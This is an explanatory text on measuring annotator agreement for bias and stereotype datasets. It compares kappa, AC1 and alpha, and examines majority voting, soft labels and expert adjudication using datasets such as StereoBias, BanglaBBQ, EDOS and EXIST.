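
### Gwet's AC1 and the case against it

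Some researchers prefer a coefficient that doesn't fall when one label is very common. The oldest such coefficient, S, assumes that all labels are equally likely, so chance agreement with two labels is always 0.5. S would be 0.84 for the 100 lopsided sentences. But as Artstein and Poesio point out, a team can raise S by adding labels that nobody uses. With a third, unused label, S for the same votes would be 0.88.

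Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a coefficient called AC1 as a more stable alternative to kappa. It has the same form as kappa but uses a different chance agreement. With two labels, this is

Aₑ = 2p(1 − p)

With more than two labels, AC1's chance agreement is the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ) over all labels, divided by one less than the number of labels, where pₖ is the share of votes for label k. For the 100 lopsided sentences, chance agreement is 0.095 instead of the 0.905 used in Fleiss' kappa, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.91.

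With two labels, the chance agreements for kappa and AC1 add up to 1. When the votes are evenly balanced, both are 0.5, so the two coefficients are equal. As one label becomes more common, chance agreement rises towards 1 for kappa and falls towards 0 for AC1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's chance agreement never exceeds 0.5, even if some annotators label completely at random.

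AC1 has a serious weakness when labels are this lopsided. It adds little to observed agreement and barely distinguishes careful annotators from people who give the same answer almost every time. If three people ignored the sentences and said yes at random 95% of the time, about 90.5% of pairs would agree on average, giving a kappa of about 0 and an AC1 of about 0.90. The annotators in the example, who did read the sentences, have an AC1 of 0.91.

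The choice between the two coefficients had a large effect in *BanglaBBQ*. Each template is a short scenario about two people. For each one, three annotators chose which of two groups the question pointed to, or said they couldn't tell. A separate set of annotators judged the Bangla versions. The table shows two of the five stereotype categories.

| Category and language | AC1 | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
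| Mental health, English | 0.798 | 0.021 |
| Mental health, Bangla | 0.880 | 0.028 |
| Age and political attitudes, English | 0.563 | 0.446 |
| Age and political attitudes, Bangla | 0.617 | 0.438 |

In both languages, mental health had the highest AC1 of the five categories and the lowest kappa, while age and political attitudes had the lowest AC1 and the highest kappa. Which stereotypes annotators appear to agree on most therefore depends on the statistic used.

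BanglaBBQ used AC1 as its main measure because nearly all the mental-health votes, 90% in English and 94% in Bangla, were for the intended group. AC1 is a reasonable choice for showing that Bangladeshis recognise these stereotypes, although these percentages show this more directly than any coefficient. But BanglaBBQ also used the English votes to remove unsuitable templates, and dropped three of the 71 about mental health. With a kappa near zero, there is little reason to expect another three annotators to reject the same three templates.

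Reporting observed agreement, prevalence and kappa would therefore be better than replacing kappa with AC1. A team can add AC1 to these figures, as long as readers can see how lopsided the votes were.

### Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha

Papers on bias annotation also use several related coefficients with misleading names. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, an older measure for two annotators, not Cohen's kappa. Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa pool everyone's votes to estimate chance agreement, while Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own proportions. Krippendorff's alpha also pools the votes but corrects for small samples.

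Artstein and Poesio compare some of these coefficients on an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. The two sorters agree on 70 utterances. One labels 30 of the 100 as statements, and the other labels 40. The alpha and AC1 values in the table are calculated from the same counts.

| Coefficient | Annotators | Basis for chance agreement | Value in the example |
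|---|---|---|---|
| Scott's pi | Two | Pooled votes | 0.341 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more | Pooled votes | 0.341 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Pooled votes, corrected for sample size | 0.344 |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Each annotator's own proportions | 0.348 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Pooled votes, with Gwet's formula | 0.450 |

Even recent guides confuse these relationships. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) describes Fleiss' kappa as a generalisation of Cohen's kappa and states that alpha is mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two annotators label everything and all disagreements count equally. But in the example, alpha is 0.344 and Cohen's kappa is 0.348. This difference is tiny, but it grows when two annotators use a label at very different rates.

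This happened in BAIT with "negativity bias", which one annotator marked in 24 articles and the other in 11. Cohen's kappa was 0.47, while Fleiss' kappa for the same labels would be about 0.43. The published figures imply that all of the stricter annotator's 11 articles were among the other's 24. Fettach and De Bie attribute the disagreement to different thresholds, and this overlap supports their explanation.

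Cohen's kappa is higher in such cases because it counts some of the difference between the annotators' rates as part of chance. Artstein and Poesio recommend a coefficient with pooled votes for measuring reliability, since different thresholds also make labels harder to reproduce. They also say the choice matters less as the number of annotators grows. In a study with 18 annotators, they found that alpha and a version based on individual proportions never differed beyond the third decimal place.

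Alpha can handle missing labels, whereas the standard formula for Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of votes for every sentence. This would be useful for a project like StereoBias, where annotators could skip distressing sentences. Tomar and colleagues don't explain how they treated any skipped sentences when they calculated kappa.

Alpha can also give some disagreements more weight than others. On a severity scale, "mild" against "severe" could count fully and "mild" against "moderate" only half. In another example by Artstein and Poesio, giving some disagreements half weight raised alpha from about 0.80 to 0.82. The team has to choose the weights, and different weights give different values for the same labels, so papers should report the weights they use.

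When all disagreements count equally and no labels are missing, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are nearly the same. For the ten sentences in the worked example, alpha is 0.606 and kappa is 0.593. For a dataset as large as StereoBias, the difference would be less than 0.0001.

### How high is high enough

The Landis and Koch scale, which Tomar and colleagues used, labels values up to 0.20 as slight agreement, up to 0.40 as fair, up to 0.60 as moderate, up to 0.80 as substantial and anything higher as almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline.

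Conventions are stricter in content analysis, where social scientists sort texts into categories to study them. Researchers there long followed a rule that values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow only tentative conclusions. Krippendorff, who proposed the rule, later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Under the original rule, the stereotype labels in StereoBias would support tentative conclusions, but the bias labels would not support even those, although their value of 0.62 counts as "substantial" under the looser convention.

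Verbal labels also do not account for prevalence. With an observed agreement of 0.92, the three annotators above would have "slight" agreement if 95% of their votes were yes and "almost perfect" agreement if the votes were balanced.

The Landis and Koch labels are even less suitable for AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable, so researchers shouldn't apply the scale to AC1. The BanglaBBQ paper still uses it to describe AC1 agreement in Bangla as substantial to almost perfect. By that scale, the three people who voted at random would also have almost perfect agreement.

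Artstein and Poesio describe choosing an adequate level of agreement as "little more than a black art". One difficulty is that labels can be good enough for one purpose but not for another. In simulations they cite by Reidsma and Carletta, agreement poorly predicted how well a program could learn from the labels. A program could learn well from unreliable labels if the disagreements were random, since random errors have no pattern to learn. But if the disagreements followed a pattern, for example because one annotator always treated jokes as harmless, the program could do badly even with fairly reliable labels.

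A kappa is more useful when compared with others computed on the same sentences, such as the two in StereoBias, or when translated into a share of sentences on which annotators disagreed. A potential user learns more from "up to 28% of the sentences may have divided the annotators" than from "substantial".

### Confidence intervals

Kappa varies somewhat from one sample of sentences to another. Statistical software often reports whether kappa differs significantly from zero, but this is rarely informative, because agreement better than chance isn't enough to justify publishing a dataset. A confidence interval, which gives a range of plausible values for kappa, is more useful. James recommends reporting one, along with prevalence and any missing labels.

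The usual way to calculate the interval is bootstrapping. For a dataset of 500 sentences, a computer draws 500 sentences at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some sentences appear several times and others not at all. It then calculates kappa using all the original votes for each drawn sentence. After a few thousand repetitions, the range covering the middle 95% of the kappa values is the 95% confidence interval. The computer must draw whole sentences rather than individual votes, because separating the votes on a sentence would destroy the agreement that kappa measures.

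The ten sentences in the worked example are far too few for a precise estimate. A standard approximation puts the interval around 0.593 at roughly 0.2 to almost 1, which covers nearly every verbal label. With 71 templates, BanglaBBQ reports a 95% interval of 0.702 to 0.875 for AC1 on mental health in English.

Tomar and colleagues don't report intervals for the kappas, but StereoBias is large enough for them to be narrow. If the votes were evenly balanced, the same approximation gives about 0.61 to 0.64 for bias and 0.76 to 0.79 for stereotype. If 90% of the votes were yes, the intervals would be nearly twice as wide but still wouldn't overlap. The gap between the two kappas is therefore too large to be due to chance in which sentences were included.

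These intervals don't show how much kappa would change with different annotators. That uncertainty can be much larger, as the wide range of alphas among Pastor and Oostdijk's teams suggests. Resampling sentences can't measure it in a dataset with only one group of three annotators, so a narrow interval can make kappa seem more precise than it is.

Rare labels require larger samples. Artstein and Poesio report Krippendorff's recommendation that each category appear often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If two annotators each use a label for half of the sentences, they will both choose it by chance on a quarter of them, so 20 sentences are enough. If they each use it for only 5%, they will both choose it by chance on one sentence in 400, so the team needs 2,000.

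### One value for a whole set of sentences

Kappa describes a set of sentences, so it can't show whether a particular sentence is reliable. Hashmat, Mirza and Raza (2025) nevertheless used it to judge single templates in *PakBBQ*, a test of bias in language models for Pakistan. They asked students which group each newly written template stereotyped and considered a template unreliable if its Fleiss' kappa was below 0.2.

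The standard formula doesn't work for a single item, because it estimates both chance agreement and observed agreement from the same few votes. If everyone agrees, both are 1, and kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero). If anyone disagrees, kappa is always −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of annotators. Five annotators who split four to one and five who split three to two both get −0.25, although the first group agreed much more. A cut-off of 0.2 would mark every template without full agreement as unreliable.

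Hashmat and colleagues may have calculated chance agreement from the whole set of templates, which would avoid this problem. But chance agreement would then be the same for every template, so kappa would only rescale the agreement on each one. In the worked example, every unanimous sentence would get 1 and every split sentence −0.36. A rule based on the votes would select the same templates and be easier to understand. BanglaBBQ, which adapted PakBBQ's procedure, used such a rule, requiring a strict majority for the intended group.

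A single kappa for a whole dataset can also hide large differences in agreement between its parts. Tomar and colleagues report only one kappa for the stereotype labels across all the topics in StereoBias, so annotators might have agreed closely about gender and hardly at all about religion. A separate kappa for each topic would help, as long as the team also reports how prevalent stereotypes are in each, since a low value might only mean that nearly every sentence on that topic contains one.

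Kappa measures how well individual annotators' votes match each other, so it doesn't directly describe the final labels. A majority label based on three votes is usually more reliable than a single vote.

### Measuring agreement before discussion

Agreement counts as evidence only when annotators work independently. Artstein and Poesio, following Krippendorff, therefore reject agreement figures from annotators who discussed their judgements, settled them by majority vote or consulted each other about problems the instructions didn't cover. They also object to adding rules to the guidelines during annotation, because some labels will then have been assigned under an earlier version.

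Even a short discussion between annotators can change kappa considerably. Suppose the three annotators in the worked example discuss their split sentences, and on the two sentences with two yes votes, the dissenter changes their vote to yes. Observed agreement rises from 0.80 to 0.93 and kappa from 0.59 to 0.86. The final labels stay the same because both sentences already had a yes majority. Three new annotators with the same guidelines would have no reason to agree more than the first three did before the discussion.

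Comparing annotators with the final labels has a similar effect. In the worked example, 27 of the 30 votes (90%) match the majority label for their sentence, although only 80% of annotator pairs agree. The figure is higher because each annotator's vote helped decide the label. If a senior annotator saw the votes before deciding, the final label isn't independent of them either.

Fettach and De Bie calculated agreement before adjudication so that the figures would reflect how hard the task was, rather than how closely the annotators matched the final labels. Their annotators completed two practice rounds, during which the team removed unreliable categories and finalised the guidelines. The annotators then labelled the 50 articles independently, and a third person reviewed every label afterwards. Kappa averaged 0.53 across the nine triggers and was also 0.53 for stereotyping. These values look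 worse than those of StereoBias, but they clearly describe independent work.

A team can still hold meetings during annotation if it saves each annotator's first answer. It can then calculate kappa from the first answers and use the revised ones for the final labels. Publishing kappa for both sets of answers would show how much of the agreement came from discussion. If a meeting leads to a new rule, the earlier kappa no longer applies to the guidelines in use. To measure agreement under the new guidelines, the annotators need to label a fresh set of sentences independently.

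## Majority voting and what it discards

Majority voting is simple and corrects occasional mistakes, but it gives the same label to a sentence that split the annotators two to one and a sentence on which they all agreed. How much that matters depends on whether the outvoted annotator made a mistake or holds a different view.

### When there is a right answer

Suppose the guidelines determine a right answer for every sentence, and each of three annotators finds it 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of the sentences (0.8³), and exactly two are right on 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The majority is therefore right on 89.6%. With five such annotators it is right on 94.2%, and with eleven on 98.8%. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now known as the jury theorem, in 1785.

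Voting makes the labels worse when annotators are wrong more often than right. If three annotators each label sarcastic sentences correctly 40% of the time, their majority vote will be correct for only 35.2% of those sentences, even if they do well on the rest of the dataset.

Annotators with similar backgrounds also tend to make the same mistakes. If one sentence in ten relies on an American allusion that none of the three annotators knows, they will all get that sentence wrong. If each is right on 88.9% of the other sentences, their individual accuracy is still 80%, but their majority is right on 86.9% of all sentences instead of 89.6%. Adding more annotators with the same gap cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

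Agreement rises at the same time, from 68% of sentences for the average pair of annotators when all the mistakes were independent to 82%. A team that compared only the agreement figures would prefer the panel with the less accurate labels. This is a risk for StereoBias, whose three Indian annotators judged mostly American sentences.

### When people disagree about the answer

The same arithmetic means something different when people understand a sentence and still disagree about it. If a fifth of a population considers a sentence harmful, a random panel of three will label it harmful only when at least two members come from that fifth, which happens 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). The table shows the chance of a "harmful" label for other panels and populations.

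| Share of the population that sees harm | Three annotators | Five annotators | Eleven annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Hiring more annotators reduces mistakes, but it also makes a minority view less likely to appear in the labels. When the population is evenly divided, either label is equally likely, however many people vote. Even a unanimous vote doesn't show that the whole population agrees. If a fifth of people see harm, three annotators will all vote "not harmful" 51.2% of the time.

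The people who object to a sentence may be the ones it is about. In that case, the label "not harmful" accurately reports what most people think but is a poor guide to whether the sentence does harm. A prescriptive team can reply that its definition decides the label, not popular opinion, but this works only for sentences where the definition gives a clear answer.

### The reliability of a panel

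Kappa measures agreement between individual votes, but each published label combines the votes of a panel. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that teams should also report the reliability of the combined ratings, which they call k-rater reliability, where k is the number of ratings per item. The most direct way to measure it is to have a second panel of the same size label every item, then calculate an agreement coefficient between the two panels' combined labels.

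Wong and Paritosh did this for WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity on a scale from 1 to 10. They had online workers rate the pairs again in two separate runs. Single ratings from the two runs had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.574, while averages of 13 ratings reached 0.940.

Because a second panel is expensive, they also tested a formula that Spearman and Brown published in 1910:

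R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Here r is the reliability of a single rating and R is the reliability of the average of k ratings. From only two ratings per word pair, the formula closely predicted the reliability of panels of every size up to 13.

The formula was designed for intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items. In a large dataset, Fleiss' kappa is almost identical to this correlation if yes counts as 1 and no as 0. For bias in StereoBias, r is 0.6239 and k is 3, so R is 1.8717 / 2.2478, or about 0.83. For stereotype, R is about 0.91.

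The 0.83 means that if three new annotators of the same kind followed the same guidelines, the share of yes votes they gave each sentence should correlate at about that level with the share the original three gave it. It doesn't mean that 83% of the labels are correct, and it doesn't apply to annotators from a different background. It also concerns average votes, whereas StereoBias uses majority labels. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent coefficient for majority votes on yes-or-no questions.

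We can't tell from kappa alone whether annotators disagree because they make mistakes or because they hold different views. Consider two invented datasets, each with a kappa of 0.6239 and equal numbers of yes and no votes. In the "slips" dataset, every sentence has a right answer, and each annotator independently misses it 10.5% of the time. In the "divided" dataset, everyone agrees on 62% of the sentences, and the population is evenly split on the other 38%. The expected vote counts are the same in both: three yes votes on 36% of the sentences, three no votes on 36%, and a split on 28%.

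Voting helps a great deal in the slips dataset, where the majority labels of two separate panels would match on 94% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.88. In the divided dataset they would match on only 81%, and kappa would stay at 0.62, because a majority of three is as random as a single vote when each annotator is equally likely to choose either label.

A team can ask three new people to label only the split sentences to find out which dataset its own resembles. The new majority would match the old one on about 87% of these sentences in the slips dataset and about half in the divided dataset.

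Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing both figures, since kappa describes the labelling process and panel reliability describes the data that people use. They leave open whether the Landis and Koch scale should apply to panels. If it did, the rating for the bias labels in StereoBias would rise from "substantial" to "almost perfect" without any change in the guidelines or the votes.

### Keeping only unanimous sentences

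A stricter team can publish only sentences on which all annotators agree. Sun did this with Reddit posts, and the share that survived varied widely by language, from 87% in German and 85% in French to 54% in English and 47% in Spanish. The figures don't separate posts that divided the annotators from posts that all three considered free of stereotypes. Even so, this uneven filtering may have left stereotypes that are more obvious in some languages than in others, which would complicate Sun's comparison of language models across the four.

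Requiring unanimity would discard many items from other datasets too. *RA-DPO* (2026) reports that annotators split two to one on 22% of the posts in EDOS, the English sexism dataset. In StereoBias, requiring unanimity could remove up to 28% of the sentences for bias and 17% for stereotype.

Majority voting discards mostly doubtful sentences, so a detector trained on the remainder has few examples near the boundary. Its test score will also be too high. For example, if a detector mislabels 15% of unanimous sentences and 40% of split ones, and 28% of the test sentences are split, its error rate is 22%. Deleting the split sentences lowers that rate to 15% without any change to the detector.

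Requiring unanimity does not preserve minority views either. For the sentence that a fifth of people consider harmful, 48% of random panels would split, which would remove the sentence from the dataset. Of the panels that agreed, 98.5% would call it harmless.

### Weighting annotators by estimated accuracy

Majority voting gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a remedy for medical assessments where several doctors had judged the same patients and nobody knew the true answers.

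For bias labels, their method starts with provisional labels, usually from a majority vote. It uses these to estimate two error rates for each annotator: how often the person says no when the answer is yes, and how often they say yes when the answer is no. It then recalculates the probability of yes for each sentence, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates. It uses the new probabilities to update the error rates, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

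One accurate annotator can then outvote two less accurate ones. If the estimated accuracy is 95% for one person and 65% for each of the other two, and yes and no are equally common, a lone yes from the accurate annotator gives odds of (0.95 / 0.05) / (0.65 / 0.35)², or about 5.5 to 1 in favour of yes, which is a probability of about 85%.

Weighting annotators by estimated reliability works well for finding crowd workers who click at random. It is riskier for bias annotation because, with no separate source of truth, the method estimates reliability largely from how often annotators agree with each other. Suppose a woman recognises patronising remarks as sexist and her two male colleagues do not. The method would treat many of her yes votes as errors and give less weight to her other yes votes, so a minority view could have even less influence than in a plain majority vote.

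With only three annotators, we can't tell from the votes whether this has happened. For yes-or-no labels, the method estimates seven unknowns: two error rates per annotator and the overall share of yes. Three annotators can produce eight patterns of votes, but the shares of these patterns add up to 1, so any seven of them determine the eighth. With as many unknowns as data points, the method can often fit the votes perfectly even if its assumption of independent mistakes is false.

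### Soft labels

EVALITA published soft labels alongside its annotators' individual answers, which avoids reducing the votes to a single answer. Training on soft labels also changes what a detector learns. If two of three annotators vote yes on a sentence, ordinary training sets the target to 1, so the detector's penalty is smallest when it is certain of yes. A soft label sets the target to 2/3, so the penalty is smallest when the detector gives yes a probability of 2/3.

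Three votes are a crude measure of opinion. For the sentence that a fifth of people find harmful, the soft label will be 0 in 51% of panels, 1/3 in 38% and higher in the remaining 10%. But these errors cancel out over many sentences, so a thousand such sentences would have an average soft label of about 0.20, while majority voting would label only about 104 of them harmful. With enough similar sentences, a detector could learn the true share from soft labels, but it would learn too low a share from majority labels.

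Soft labels don't record who voted which way, or why. Three yes votes out of six could come from the three women on a panel or from three people who misread a joke.

### Predicting individual annotators

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept each annotator's labels separate during training. Their model has a shared part that processes the text and a separate output for each annotator, trained only on that person's labels. Developers can take the majority of the predicted votes, or treat a wide spread between them as a sign that people would disagree. Across seven yes-or-no tasks, the method did at least as well as training on majority labels.

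The design would suit StereoBias, because the same three people labelled the whole dataset, but it is a poor fit for large crowds. *Overview of EXIST 2023* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which 1,065 people labelled 10,034 tweets, with six votes per tweet. Each person labelled only about 57 tweets on average, which is very little for a detector to learn from. The detector also has no output for anyone who wasn't among the original annotators.

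*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) estimates how the people a text targets would rate it. One part of the system predicts which group a text targets, and another predicts a person's rating from the text, the person's demographic details and their answers to survey questions, including questions about their experiences online. Together, the two parts estimate how members of the group would rate the text, even if few of them rated it. The system was 22% better than a baseline at predicting individual ratings and 33% better at predicting how much the ratings varied.

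This approach could reverse the label of the sentence that a fifth of people consider harmful, if most of that fifth belong to the targeted group. Before using the method, the team has to make a moral or policy decision about whether the group's opinion should count for more. Individual members may also disagree with the group's average.

### StereoBias detectors

Tomar and colleagues trained six language models on 72% of StereoBias and tested them on 20%, or about 1,000 sentences. Some versions learned only one label, and others learned both together. The table compares their macro-F1 scores with the annotators' kappas.

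| | Bias | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' Fleiss' kappa | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Models trained on one label | 0.72–0.74 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Models trained on both labels | 0.73–0.77 | 0.81–0.90 |

Every model detected stereotypes better than bias, and kappa was also higher for stereotypes. This match is only weak evidence that more consistent labels produced better detectors, because with two labels the orders would match half the time by chance. Stereotypes may also be easier to detect in this dataset because many of the neutral sentences are about unrelated topics.

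Bias scores also vary greatly between datasets. RoBERTa-large, one of the six models, scored 0.62 for bias on ToxicBias, a set of toxic online comments, and 0.86 on BABE, a set of news sentences. That difference is larger than the difference between its bias and stereotype scores on StereoBias.

The kappas are more useful as a rough guide to how high a detector could score. If yes and no votes were equally common, a fourth annotator similar to the first three would match the majority label for bias on about 81% of the sentences, assuming the disagreements came from divided opinion, or about 87%, assuming they came from slips. For stereotype, the figures would be 89% and 93%. Macro-F1 would then be close to the share of correct answers, so the best stereotype detector, at 0.90, would be about as good as a fourth annotator, while the best bias detector, at 0.77, would be worse. Inconsistent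 labels alone probably don't explain the lower scores for bias.

Final labels can also make a reasonable answer look like an error. A model trained on one label at a time classified "Blacks don't get into nature very much" as a stereotype but not as bias. Tomar and colleagues count this as a mistake, and they treat the answer from the model trained on both labels, which adds "bias", as an improvement. Either answer is defensible, and one of the three annotators may have agreed with the first.

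### Competitions that score the full votes

EXIST, a yearly competition to detect sexism on social media, lets researchers compare system rankings based on majority labels with rankings based on all the votes. For the 2023 edition, Plaza and colleagues collected votes from six people per tweet, chosen to vary in gender and age. In "hard" evaluation, they compared each system's answers with the majority label. Six votes can tie, and 269 of the 2,076 test tweets (13%) had no majority label. In "soft" evaluation, systems gave a probability for each label and were scored on how closely these probabilities matched the shares of votes.

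Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) report in *What Majority Labels Hide* that the team ranked first in hard evaluation came only 14th to 16th in soft evaluation. Each team could submit up to three versions of its system, which may explain the range. Part of the drop could come from overconfidence. A system that is almost certain of every answer can match nearly all the majority labels even if its probabilities are far from a four-to-two vote. Such a system may be a good choice for sorting tweets into two categories, but developers who want to know how users would divide should choose a system by its soft score.

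The latest competition of this kind is the 2026 edition of EXIST, which used 8,294 memes and short videos. The organisers also recorded some viewers' eye movements, heart rates and brain activity. The 122 teams submitted 783 sets of predictions for majority labels and 523 for soft labels. When scoring predictions against majority labels, the organisers still leave out items without a sufficient majority.

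Systems trained on soft labels ranked both high and low. Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, trained a system to predict vote shares in stages, with later predictions about a meme depending on earlier ones. It came first in soft evaluation for identifying the type of sexism in a meme, and fourth in the two other meme tasks. The system in *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (2026) also learned from soft labels, but came 40th in soft evaluation and 49th in hard evaluation at identifying a meme's intention.

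A separate series, Learning With Disagreements, tests whether systems can predict individual annotators' labels as well as shares of votes. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition, in which 15 teams worked on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference. The three best systems first predicted each annotator's label, then combined the predictions into shares. This suggests that knowing who voted helps even when the task is only to predict the shares.

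The winning system improved greatly with examples of an annotator's earlier labels, but hardly at all with demographic details. Another team's smaller model did benefit from knowing nationality and ethnicity. Predicting individual annotators' labels was especially difficult in the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators. There, only the winner did significantly better than always guessing the most common label.

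Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so Leonardelli and colleagues couldn't measure how well the systems would predict the judgements of new annotators. A platform with millions of users would need such predictions.

### Errors on contested comments

Bazaid and Zubiaga used MuDAS, a dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, to examine where detectors go wrong. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist. Their overall kappa was 0.53, and they disagreed on 34% of the comments.

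The researchers trained two Arabic language models on the majority labels and gave GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model, the annotators' definition and some examples. The three models were wrong on 30–45% of the contested comments, but on only 9–23% of the unanimous ones. When three annotators split two to one, one of them disagrees with the majority label, so a randomly chosen annotator would be "wrong" a third of the time. The models therefore did about as well on contested comments as the annotators.

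GPT-5.6 Terra and the better Arabic model had similar macro-F1 scores, 0.80 and 0.77, but tended to make opposite errors. Between 71% and 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false alarms. These included 35 comments giving religious or modesty advice that both Arabic models had classified correctly. All three annotators had considered 23 of those comments not sexist. The Arabic models more often missed indirect sexism, such as a comment about a wife's duty to obey. A platform that chose between the models by macro-F1 alone wouldn't know whether the one it chose was more likely to delete acceptable comments or leave sexist ones up.

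When Bazaid and Zubiaga sorted 245 errors by hand, they found 19 false alarms on derogatory generalisations about women that had the majority label "not sexist". One annotator had voted "sexist" on 14 of them. A model that flagged any of those 14 matched that annotator's vote, but its answer counted as an error because the majority had voted the other way.

Training the Arabic models on soft labels made no clear difference to macro-F1, but it changed how closely their predictions matched the vote shares. The predictions moved closer on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, and further away on unanimous comments in six of eight, probably because the models had become less certain about everything. For example, lowering a prediction from 0.95 to 0.80 brings it closer to a two-to-one vote but further from a unanimous one. Training a separate output for each annotator reduced the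 average distance from the vote shares slightly more than soft labels did, though the effect varied between dialects and training setups.

None of the methods tested reliably identified the comments that would divide people. Bazaid and Zubiaga measured how well the models ranked contested comments above unanimous ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Arabic models scored between 0.58 and 0.67, while a simple program that looked only at which words a comment contained scored about 0.6. A platform that wants human moderators to review contested comments therefore can't rely on these models to find them and would still need several people to read each comment.

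## Senior adjudication of disagreements

A team can ask a senior annotator or an expert to decide the label instead of counting votes. The effect on the dataset depends on which sentences that person reviews and whether they are allowed to overrule the annotators.

### Four designs

| Design | What the senior person sees | Can a two-to-one label change? | Can a unanimous label change? |
|---|---|---|---|
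| Breaking ties | Sentences without a majority | No | No |
| Deciding every split | All split sentences | Yes | No |
| Leading a discussion | Split or flagged sentences | Yes | Only if someone flags it |
| Reviewing with power to overrule | Any sentence | Yes | Yes |

*AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan et al., 2025) used the first design. Three researchers labelled 644 interview excerpts as positive, neutral or negative, and two matching votes settled the label. If all three chose different labels, a senior expert decided after reading the transcript and the researchers' written reasons.

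The "super-judge" in GSI:detect, the Italian stereotype task at EVALITA, has an even smaller role, breaking ties only over which of six categories a stereotype belongs to, such as competence or personality, because the dataset needs a single answer there. If the annotators split two to two on whether a text contains a stereotype at all, the dataset records the tie as a soft label of 0.5.

If a senior adjudicator decides every split, a lone dissenter has more influence, because one vote is enough to take the decision away from the other two annotators. In a discussion, the senior person has to persuade the others. Only a review of all the labels can correct mistakes that every annotator made, but it takes the most work. Fettach and De Bie could do one for BAIT because it had only 50 articles.

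In their survey of labelling projects, Klie and colleagues distinguish "manual tie breaking", where a person looks only at items without a majority, from "manual curation", where a person inspects and corrects items in general. Of the roughly 200 projects that had to combine several votes, 14% used manual curation, and another 8% had extra workers or experts break ties. The true shares could be much higher, since Klie and colleagues often found no clear description of the method. Klie classified all the papers alone, though with several rounds of checking.

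Of the 135 hate speech datasets that Wang and colleagues examined, 48 resolved disagreements by simple majority, 27 by bringing in people from outside the original group of annotators, and 8 by holding meetings. Nine discarded the disputed texts.

### What the senior annotator in StereoBias could have done

The senior annotator in StereoBias may have resolved three-way splits over a sentence's topic, which has six options, or reviewed sentences that someone had flagged even though they already had a majority label. Bias and stereotype were decided by three yes-or-no votes, which can't tie unless someone skipped a sentence.

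Tomar and colleagues don't say which of these happened or how often. If the senior annotator settled only topics, majority vote decided all the bias and stereotype labels. If the senior annotator decided every split, one person could have determined up to about 1,410 bias labels and 860 stereotype labels, the highest numbers of split sentences consistent with the two kappas.

The stated purpose of the review was to keep the labels consistent. This hints that the reviewers overrode some labels, because making similar sentences match usually means changing some of them. But the published labels for remarks about one person are still inconsistent, so the review probably didn't cover all such remarks.

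### Sexist comments: a different trigger for each question

EDOS combines two of the designs. In *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) describe collecting 10,000 comments from Reddit and 10,000 from Gab, a social network marketed as a free-speech rival to Twitter. Annotators judged whether each comment was sexist, meaning abusive towards women because of their gender, openly or by implication. They also assigned each sexist comment one of four categories, such as threats or derogation, and one of 11 finer types.

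The project was explicitly prescriptive, and its guidelines contained definitions, clarifying notes, examples and edge cases. Kirk and colleagues decided not to use crowd workers after pilots showed a marked difference in quality. They recruited 19 women who had each passed a difficult test of 200 comments covering all 11 types. The annotators received new batches every two weeks for two months, and the team used their feedback to improve the guidelines.

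Three annotators labelled each comment. If they weren't unanimous on whether it was sexist, an expert decided. For the categories and finer types, two matching votes were enough, and an expert decided only when no two annotators agreed. The experts were two of the paper's authors, both women, and two of the most experienced annotators.

The stricter rule makes sense for the first question, where a tie-breaking rule would never have sent comments to the experts. An error on that question is also more serious, because only comments labelled "sexist" go on to the finer questions.

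The experts' decisions could affect the dataset considerably. If annotators split on 22% of the comments, as *RA-DPO* reports, the experts decided whether about 4,400 comments were sexist. Labelling 60% of these comments sexist instead of 40% would add about 880 sexist comments, nearly a fifth of the 4,854 in the final dataset. Kirk and colleagues released the individual annotations, so anyone can count how often the experts sided with the lone dissenter.

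Experienced annotators make useful adjudicators because they know from practice where the guidelines are unclear. But a team that promotes them should make sure they don't adjudicate comments they have already labelled.

### East Asian prejudice: experts who could choose a new label

Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media*, describe their experts' work in much more detail. They collected 20,000 English tweets from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, half chosen because they used hashtags hostile to East Asia. Their 26 annotators had at least four weeks' training from an earlier hate speech project. Two annotators labelled each tweet as hostility, criticism, counter-speech, discussion of prejudice, or neutral.

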